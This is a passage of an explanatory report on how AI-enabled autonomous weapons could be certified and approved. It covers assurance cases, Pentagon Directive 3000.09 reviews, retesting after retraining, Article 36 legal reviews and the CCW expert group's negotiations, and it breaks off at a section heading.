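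### What a certifier can ask of each design

The evidence available to a certifier depends on how much of the weapon's behaviour comes from training. For a drone that attacks radars on a stored list, the certifier can ask for the conventional record linking each requirement to code and tests, along with proofs and scenario checks of the drone's rules. The certifier should also ask who put each radar signal on the list and how they ruled out civilian radars, because even a perfect proof of the software would not reveal that somebody had entered an airport's radar by mistake.

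For a weapon in which one network turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands, the certifier can ask for the training data, the scoring rule and trials of the complete weapon. The network would produce no labels for testers to check. Ellis and colleagues focus on modular designs partly because people can see what each part is responsible for. EASA's draft guidance has only just begun to cover reinforcement learning, so a certifier would have little established practice to follow for a weapon that learned by trial and error.

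A certifier can ask for more kinds of evidence about a hybrid weapon: proofs of the rules, an AMLAS case for the classifier, and trials that measure how often a checker repeats the classifier's mistakes. EASA's framework leaves room for such combinations. Under it, developers may be unable to open the "black box" of a trained network completely, but they then need other measures to deal with the remaining risk. A checker that uses position or a list of hospitals could be one such measure, and would usually deserve more credit than a second network that uses the same image.

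Another risk with hybrid weapons is that separate groups of specialists will each review and approve only their own part. Kapusta and colleagues describe a case in which security testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers whether a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. To prevent this, one person or team needs responsibility for the whole argument and the authority to order tests of the assembled weapon.

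### How safe the weapon must be

An assurance case needs a standard for its main claim, but the methods described here do not set one for weapons. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk and leave each programme to decide how much is acceptable. People disagree about whether the standard should be a fixed failure rate or a comparison with soldiers or existing weapons.

A fixed rate, such as one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, is the easiest standard to test, and developers cannot weaken it by choosing a poor comparison. But it can rule out a weapon that would save lives. If soldiers would attack the wrong target once in 200 missions, rejecting a munition that does so once in 500 of the same missions would mean more wrongful attacks.

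Requiring the weapon to be at least as safe as trained soldiers avoids this problem. Paterson and colleagues similarly suggest basing the permitted number of missed stop signs on a careful and competent driver. An army would need records of its soldiers' mistakes and would have to decide whether to compare the weapon with average soldiers or good ones.

The comparison can also be misleading if autonomous weapons make attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent. Soldiers who make 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target once in 200 will make five wrongful attacks. If autonomous munitions hit the wrong target only once in 400 attacks, but the army uses them for 4,000, there will be ten wrongful attacks even though each attack is less likely to go wrong.

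Others would compare the weapon with those it replaces. In aviation, EASA (2026) holds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare an AI component with the available alternatives, including a person, and to accept some risk of failure if the weapon fails in ways that do little harm. A fair comparison with an artillery shell has to include the people who choose and check its targets. The shell cannot tell a tank from a bus, so a munition that occasionally confuses them might be an improvement. But an observer has often chosen the shell's target, and the gun crew knows roughly where it will land, whereas a munition that searches 100 square kilometres could strike anywhere in that area.

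A low error rate may also not be enough if the weapon has poor grounds for its answers. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a soldier who sees Médecins Sans Frontières treating someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion may be correct, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters. Devitt argues that a drone that normally combines its camera with intelligence reports and an operator's judgement may have to withdraw if it has only the camera. A rule on lost sources would be a sensible addition to any of the standards, because an error rate measured with all three sources does not apply when only one is working.

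The best starting point is probably to compare the weapon with the least harmful alternative that could achieve the same military aim, as long as the comparison counts total harm as well as harm per attack. A fixed upper limit on harm is still useful, because being slightly better than a very bad alternative is a poor reason to approve a weapon.

### Confirmation bias

Developers who set out to argue that a weapon is safe may notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of assurance cases in general. She argues that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

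In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The project's independent adviser did not prevent the failure.

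Defenders of assurance cases reply that the bias comes from how people write and review them. The Nimrod review proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge, whereas a test report with a single accuracy figure may hide the assumptions behind it. As a practical safeguard, AMLAS tells testers to collect verification images with an "adversarial mindset" and keep them from the developers.

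These replies are reasonable, but a list of doubts written by the developers will contain only those that occurred to them. They may also be under pressure to deliver the weapon on time. A certifier could reduce the bias by hiring a separate team, paying it for each serious mistake it finds in the classifier, and requiring the developers to answer every one before the weapon enters service.

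## How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

In the United States, the certifier is a group of three senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon twice unless it is exempt. The Department of Defense sets out the procedure in Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the current one in January 2023.

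The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Designers have to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to launch. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator input after activation.

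### Which weapons need senior review

Suppose the Army wants to buy the tank-hunting munition and let it choose its own targets. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The munition is therefore covered, and the Army next checks whether its intended use fits one of four exemptions from senior review:

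| Exempt use | Example |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously | A missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose |
| Defence of a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, aimed at equipment and supervised by an operator | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Defence of a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle, also aimed at equipment and supervised | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones |
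| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

None of these fits a munition that hunts tanks by itself, so it needs senior review. If the Army removed the autonomous mode and had an operator choose every tank, the munition could skip the review even with the same classifier inside it, because autonomy triggers the review rather than the use of a learned component. This makes some sense because an operator can reject a wrong target, but it makes less sense if the classifier sends the operator 99 wrong flags along with 99 correct ones and the operator has only seconds to look at each.

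An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review. Officials are supposed to record the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. A commander who later wants to use the weapon outside the exemption needs specific approval.

### The two approvals

The first approval comes before formal development, which for most programmes begins after a preliminary design review. The three reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports both reviews.

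At the first review, the Army has a design and some plans but no finished weapon. The reviewers verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgement
- the munition will finish its attack within the time and area they intend, and will otherwise stop or ask for more input
- the design and the way troops will use it take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets
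- the design minimises failures and their consequences
- the Army has plans for realistic testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

By the second review, the Army must have demonstrated that the controls, training and tactics let people use the munition with appropriate judgement and care. Operators must be able to understand its controls and limitations. The reviewers also verify the test results, the completed legal review, and a system for detecting changes in the environment, the input data or the way troops use the weapon. This last requirement suits a learned component because it amounts to watching for distribution shift.

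The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the military bought it. The military would therefore need the second review before sending a munition into battle, even if it called the munition a prototype, but it can fly the prototype on a test range without that approval.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the review to happen later, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could remain in service without it.

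### Realistic trials and rapid reprogramming

The directive's testing section applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. NOTUS reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. It contains duties that apply to AI, but they are too general to serve as a protocol.

Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. In tests of the munition, the team playing the enemy should therefore be free to park pipe trailers beside its guns, paint red crosses on trucks or jam satellite navigation, and to invent new tricks once the developers have dealt with these. A script of approved decoys would test only the countermeasures its writers had imagined.

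Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when the parts work together. They can't write a test for a particular behaviour they haven't anticipated, but they can run many varied trials and simulations and investigate anything strange, such as two munitions that repeatedly follow each other instead of searching.

For a weapon that uses AI, the tests must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms "on new input data". The reviewers then check that reprogramming would be fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in service. Reprogramming a trained classifier generally means retraining it. The testers could withhold one kind of vehicle from the developers until the trials, then time how long they take to collect pictures of it, retrain the network and load it onto the munition.

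Suppose the Army takes four days to change the network. The new network may be worse at recognising ambulances, and the directive also requires retesting after changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". At 20 flights a day, repeating the 2,995 failure-free flights that support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take 150 days. Showing that the Army can change the network in four days would therefore not show that it can check whether the change is safe in that time.

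Simulation can shorten the retest, and the directive calls for such automated tools whenever feasible. The programme must also identify its critical safety features. A boundary monitor is an obvious one, with its own code and tests. The ability to recognise an ambulance has no separate code, so testers may not think of it as a feature unless somebody lists it.

### Operating states and the state transition matrix

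The directive is more specific about changes to a weapon's "operating states". An operating state is a value, or list of values, that reflects the status of the system. A "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move from one state to another. For a simplified munition, it might look like this:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To break off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
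| **Track** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Attack** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Break off** | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Testers can check that the munition makes the 11 permitted moves correctly, then try to provoke the five forbidden ones, such as going from searching to attacking without tracking first.

If programmers add a fifth state, in which the munition circles a vehicle for a second look, the matrix grows from 16 entries to 25. The nine new entries give testers a list of what to examine. Under the directive, each new or revised state gets its own additional tests, and changes to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's office for realistic trials, decides how much testing to order.

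This is a sensible way to manage programmed software, because a programmer who changes the weapon's behaviour often changes a state or a move between states. Retraining usually changes neither. Let s be the munition's current state, x the camera image and c(x) the classifier's label. Then

next state = T(s, c(x)),

where T is the written rule for moving between states. One part of T says that the munition goes from search to track when the label is "tank". Retraining changes c and leaves T alone. If the new classifier labels snow-covered ambulances as tanks, the munition will start tracking ambulances, and every entry in the matrix will be the same as before.

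Testers could try to solve this by treating the network's internal activity as part of the operating state. But a network with only 300 neurons, each on or off, has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, so the matrix would need up to 2⁶⁰⁰ entries. Almost any retraining would also change the patterns and so make the updated system look like a new weapon.

A better option is to replace some of the matrix's yes entries with measured rates. If ambulances triggered the munition's switch from search to track on one pass in 100 before retraining and three in 100 afterwards, the new matrix would show the increase. Testers would need several hundred ambulances per version to detect a difference of this size reliably, and separate figures for snow, darkness and anything else that affects the classifier.

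The directive calls for appropriate tests after any further change, including retraining a network, and testers must look for new states and other relevant changes. But its clearest trigger for a full retest is a new state, which retraining would seldom create.

### "Sufficient confidence" without a number

The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated and that failures will be rare and limited. The directive does not specify a maximum rate of unintended engagements, a number of trials or a confidence level. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

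Two programmes could therefore interpret the same requirement very differently. One might stop testing after 59 missions without a wrongful attack, which rules out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Another might continue to 2,995 missions without one, which rules out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence. Over 1,000 missions in similar conditions, a system at the first limit would be expected to make about 50 wrongful attacks, and a system at the second about one.

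A single numerical threshold for every weapon would be a mistake, since a gun defending a ship in open water and a munition flying over a town pose different risks. The directive allows for this by tying the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. It also has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Its drafters evidently thought numerical thresholds would be useful, but left others to determine them.

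The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the directive instead calls for testable requirements that implement the Pentagon's ethical principles, such as reliability and traceability. This division avoids the hard part. An engineer can readily write a requirement for the fuze or the navigation unit, but the programme most needs one for the classifier, with a stated limit on how often it may mistake an ambulance for a tank.

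### When retraining needs a new review

The directive never mentions retraining. A modified weapon needs both senior approvals again if certain things about it "substantially differ" from the approved version and put it outside the scope of the earlier approval. These are its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and the countermeasures its developers expect from an enemy. Applied to the munition, a reasonable reading would be:

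| Reason for retraining | What differs from the approved munition | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same tanks in the same valley | The weights | Retesting only |
| Adding armed pickup trucks as targets | The target set | New senior review |
| Sending the munition to a snowy region | The operating environment | New senior review |
| The enemy has started painting red crosses on trucks | The expected countermeasures | New senior review, unless the first one covered this trick |

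The top row is the hardest to apply because it depends on what counts as an algorithm. If the weights are part of the algorithm, every retraining changes it, and the reviewers have to decide each time whether the change is substantial. If the algorithm is only the network's structure and training procedure, an army could replace every weight without changing the algorithm. This second reading leaves out the weights, which determine what the munition attacks, though it would be convenient for a programme that updates monthly.

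The reviewers could avoid this argument by setting error limits on the hidden set of difficult test cases described earlier and withdrawing approval from any version that exceeded a limit.

The limits should apply to the difference from the version the reviewers approved, which is also the comparison in the directive. Suppose each monthly update raises the share of ambulances labelled as tanks by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks substantial, but after a year a share that started at 1% has more than doubled, to 2.2%.

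The service that owns the weapon first decides whether to ask for a review. If it asks, the working group advises on whether the weapon needs senior approval. A service whose programme is behind schedule has a reason not to ask, because a review could delay the programme further.

### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, no update appears to have been published. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive to keep up with changes in AI.

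In the memorandum, the White House requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while also ensuring through rigorous testing that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". This is a worthwhile aim for engineers, but no certifier can fully confirm that a system achieves it, because nobody can list every condition the designer did not intend.

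Two other orders in the memorandum could matter more to testers than the update. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems to the White House for review. The memorandum also orders plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A shared range could make realistic trials less scarce, especially for small companies that cannot afford their own.

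Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the present directive works. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has applied the review process or to which weapons. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would help. According to NOTUS, it would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, along with details of its AI safety tests. The draft also forbids using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement but, like the directive, does not define those levels.

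### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. He issued a memo in late September and a corrected copy on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force that coordinates the military's defences against drones.

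The correction mostly concerns the role of lawyers. The September version assigned a particular deputy general counsel to help coordinate fielding reviews, and the November version removes that assignment. Components now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

Many counter-drone weapons are already exempt from senior review under the directive, because they only jam drones or because an operator supervises them while they defend a base, so the memo mainly puts pressure on their ordinary approvals. Recording the risk of a delay is a good idea, since a base without defences can lose people while officials deliberate. But a reviewer who knows that every refusal will be recorded as a risk may approve a doubtful weapon to avoid the entry. The record would be fairer if it also included the reviewer's reasons for the delay and any harm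 that followed an approval.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets the deadlines. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start operating by 1 October 2027.

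Project Agincourt's leaders will try a new way of buying weapons that connects operators directly with developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. According to the article, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A separate Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

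Troops who will use a munition quickly notice some of its faults, such as being hard to launch or losing its target in smoke. But a commander who has to deploy thousands of munitions by a deadline is badly placed to decide that they need another six months of trials. An independent tester has less to lose by recommending the delay.

A collection of strikes chosen because somebody saw them succeed cannot give a failure rate, though the close link between operators and developers also makes it tempting to treat success in combat as evidence of reliability. Combat does test a weapon against an adaptive enemy, which is hard to imitate on a test range. But troops are far more likely to learn that a munition missed a tank than that it hit a farmer's truck behind enemy lines. Combat results would be much more useful if the military recorded every launch, including those with an unknown result, and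 investigated a random sample.

### The argument for speed

In a January speech, Hegseth said that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, states that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

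The argument is strong where people are too slow to respond. If 50 drones attack a ship at once, its crew may not be able to approve each shot, and a slightly unreliable defence may be better than none. Enemies also change their equipment and tactics, so a classifier that passes two years of tests may enter service after the vehicles it recognises are no longer on the battlefield. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy on this technology can be outdated within six months.

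But the case for urgency varies widely between weapons. It is strongest for supervised defences against missiles and drones, many of which are already exempt from senior review. It is weaker for a munition that searches for targets among civilians. In that situation a commander can often wait or use a different weapon, and a mistake kills people who posed no threat.

In a September letter, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war, an objection that would apply even if the weapons never hit a wrong target.

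Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, is less worried about the coming update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong reason to reject a munition that crashes or attacks their own troops. They have less incentive to find out about wrongful attacks on strangers, because these may never come to light, so a formal review is more useful for detecting that kind of failure.

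Testing can also become faster without becoming less thorough. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, compared the Pentagon's testing rules with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design develops, collect users' feedback throughout and use detailed digital copies of their products. GAO found these practices largely missing from the rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending. It made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part.

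A tester involved early in development could tell the munition's developers that they have no pictures of ambulances in snow while there is still time to collect some. If testers found this only at the end of development, the military would either delay the munition or field it anyway.

### Who is available to check

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its principles for "responsible AI". The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about one use each, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most had at least begun to set up oversight and apply the principles.

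The individual answers were less reassuring. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. That may be a good sign, since it means the teams looked for risks. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

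The ten projects included tools that are not weapons, and some were at an early stage, so these answers do not show that three autonomous weapons will go unmonitored. Ten projects out of 378 are also too few to estimate how common the problems are. But the directive requires a working plan for monitoring before an autonomous weapon passes its second review, so a team that reaches that review without knowing who will do the monitoring is not ready for approval.

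The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. A council where the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 have to verify that an AI weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, but Military Times reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

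The chief digital and AI officer, who heads the division's parent office and advises the secretary of defense on AI in weapons, also has a new superior. Since August 2025, the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The under secretary is one of the three reviewers at the first approval, so the officer may now find it harder to object to a weapon that the under secretary favours.

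The office of the director of operational test and evaluation, a separate body, has also become smaller. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, the office sets the standards for realistic trials of these weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and directs much of the retesting after changes. A missile with fixed software needs the office's attention only occasionally. If 20 programmes each retrained a classifier monthly, they would produce 240 new versions a year, or about five for every person in the office.

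The services carry out most tests themselves, so the office would not have to examine all 240 in detail. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and with fewer people to review them, the Pentagon is more likely to accept the developers' own description of a change.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In a public dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for them. GAO reports that the Pentagon's January AI strategy, by contrast, directs the department to use models free of usage policies that may restrict lawful military applications.

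The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from military contracts, and Anthropic sued. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given the limits Anthropic had built into it and their unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

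In a related case, federal judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August, and her decision remained in effect. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Hegseth praised the September ruling, while Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Amodei and the court's majority use "reliable" differently. Amodei worries that a model in a weapon might make mistakes, such as attacking the wrong people. The majority worried that the model might not do what the military asks because its maker had restricted it. A model that obeys every order could still mistake an ambulance for a tank, so the ruling does not settle whether Claude, or any similar model, could choose targets accurately enough. Settling that would take trials of a complete weapon.

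NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to stop a supplier from disabling a system during a war. It would also make trials of the system more meaningful, because the supplier could not replace the tested model with an untested version without approval.

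## Legal review and treaty proposals for weapons that learn

Both of the Pentagon's approvals require a legal review, in which lawyers assess whether American forces could use the weapon lawfully. Most other states have agreed by treaty to carry out similar reviews. Lawyers cannot measure how often a classifier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, so they rely on the engineers' evidence, and any gaps in that evidence carry over into the review.

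### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A state that imports a weapon cannot simply rely on the exporter's review, because the two states may have joined different treaties. Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review, so some states use a legal office and others a committee that includes engineers and doctors.

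The United States has not ratified the protocol but has required its own legal reviews since 1974. Lawyers check whether a weapon is banned by a specific rule, would cause unnecessary suffering, or is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.

No international body checks the result of a legal review. States do not have to publish their reviews and rarely do. Two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition without either having to explain why.

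Two further rules apply to each attack. Distinction allows attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. When lawyers review a rifle, they can leave both judgements to the soldier who will fire it. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the commander's last decision, so lawyers must also ask whether the commander will know enough at launch to apply these rules.

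### What lawyers need from engineers

To judge distinction, lawyers need separate error rates for each type of object. Suppose testers show the tank-hunting munition 3,330 civilian vehicles, and it labels three of them as tanks. That is an error rate of about 0.1%, but the breakdown is less reassuring:

| Vehicle | Number tested | Labelled as tanks | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
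|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| Buses | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Ambulances | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

The munition made no mistakes on ambulances, but the testers showed it so few that it might still attack nearly one in ten.

Lawyers also need to know the operating domain, because they can approve a weapon for some circumstances and not others. The munition might be lawful in an empty desert valley and unlawful in a town. The approval should state these limits in terms that a commander can check before launch.

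To judge whether an attack is proportionate, a commander has to estimate the civilian harm in advance. Suppose an army launches 40 munitions, and each has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian car with three people inside. On average, 40 × 0.02 × 3 = 2.4 civilians will be in the cars hit, which the commander can weigh against the expected destruction of about 39 tanks. But all 40 munitions use the same network. If their mistakes always occur together, the average is still 2.4, but 49 operations in 50 will harm no civilians, and in the other one the munitions will hit 40 cars carrying 120 people. Lawyers therefore need evidence about how predictable the weapon is as well as its average error rate.

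Reviewers should also be able to trace the training data to its sources and read the instructions given to its labellers. If the labellers were told to mark every man with a rifle as a combatant, the network has learned a legal rule that no lawyer approved, and that rule would be wrong wherever farmers carry rifles to protect their animals.

### Reviewing software that changes

Article 36 refers to new weapons, so lawyers have to decide whether a retrained network makes a weapon new. The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on this question and others from 2024 to 2026. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), calls for states to review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

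This is a sensible trigger because it depends on the weapon's behaviour. But engineers can tell whether retraining had a significant impact only by testing the new version, so they would have to test every version, even if few needed legal review.

Changes in the world can make a weapon unlawful to use even if its software stays the same. For example, an enemy might replace its army trucks with the same pickups that local farmers drive. A review triggered only by modifications to the weapon would miss this. One solution is for legal approval to expire after a fixed period, such as six months, unless lawyers renew it using recent field data.

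The December draft applies its measures throughout a weapon's life, so lawyers could be involved continuously. They could approve the labelling instructions before training, set error limits before the tests and return after any suspected wrongful attack. Involving lawyers early has the same advantage as involving testers early. But lawyers who helped set the limits may be reluctant to say later that the limits were too loose, so different lawyers should conduct the final review.

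It can also be unclear what the lawyers should review. The expert group's final report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this definition could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, which states might then have to review under Article 36. The wide definition does have an advantage for learned components. If one target-recognition program is used in ten kinds of drone, retraining it changes all ten, and a separate review of each drone could miss the common cause of their errors.

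### The disagreement over unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

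The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, but it may look the same afterward. The restriction would therefore suit trained classifiers, because they learn to identify objects by their appearance.

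Russia opposes additional restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and has argued that more autonomy could reduce the number of misidentified targets.

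Existing law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so these states can fairly ask what a new ban would add. A treaty could set a common minimum for the evidence a state needs before using an autonomous weapon. At present, one state could require far more testing than another, and both could say they had followed the law. But a treaty that banned "unpredictable" weapons without specifying tests would leave states much the same freedom.

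The possible benefits that Russia and the United States describe are also a reason to word any ban carefully. If an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than artillery would, banning every weapon whose behavior people cannot fully explain might lead to more civilian deaths. This argument depends on measured error rates, which national reviews do not have to disclose.

### What the expert group agreed

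The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group adopted its nonbinding final report by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

Under the December draft, states should test and evaluate their weapons, including through realistic simulations of operational environments, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. By July, the draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC. At one point the testing paragraph no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia asked for it to be restored, according to a United Nations transcript.

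The wording on predictability was more contentious. On 3 September, the chair tried to define the terms more clearly, acknowledging that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It also leaves out design and development, which is when engineers choose the training data.

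The chair described what remains as measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The final report also restricts weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. An engineer could still use error rates to show that people understand a weapon's effects, but the removal of "reliability" makes it easier for a state to argue that it does not have to supply error rates.

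The December draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human involvement, including through real-time machine learning. A paragraph on mission parameters was still in the text hours before the text was adopted. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says she understands the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised.

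This wording has a gap because it covers changes to the mission but not to the classifier. If the authorised parameters are "attack tanks in this valley for one hour", a classifier that keeps learning could begin to label farm trailers as tanks, and the munition would attack them without changing the target type, the area or the time.

The December draft also called for limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. A cap on attacks is especially useful because it does not depend on the classifier and a simple counter can enforce it. A group of munitions limited to five attacks can make at most five wrongful ones. The draft would also have restricted these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. The ICRC regretted that the July version no longer limited the weapons to objects that are military by nature.

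The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, but Turkey's statement indicates that the paragraph on reviews later used the stronger "must". Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said it read this as requiring each state to follow only its existing obligations, which would mean that the change creates no new duty.

### What the November review conference decided

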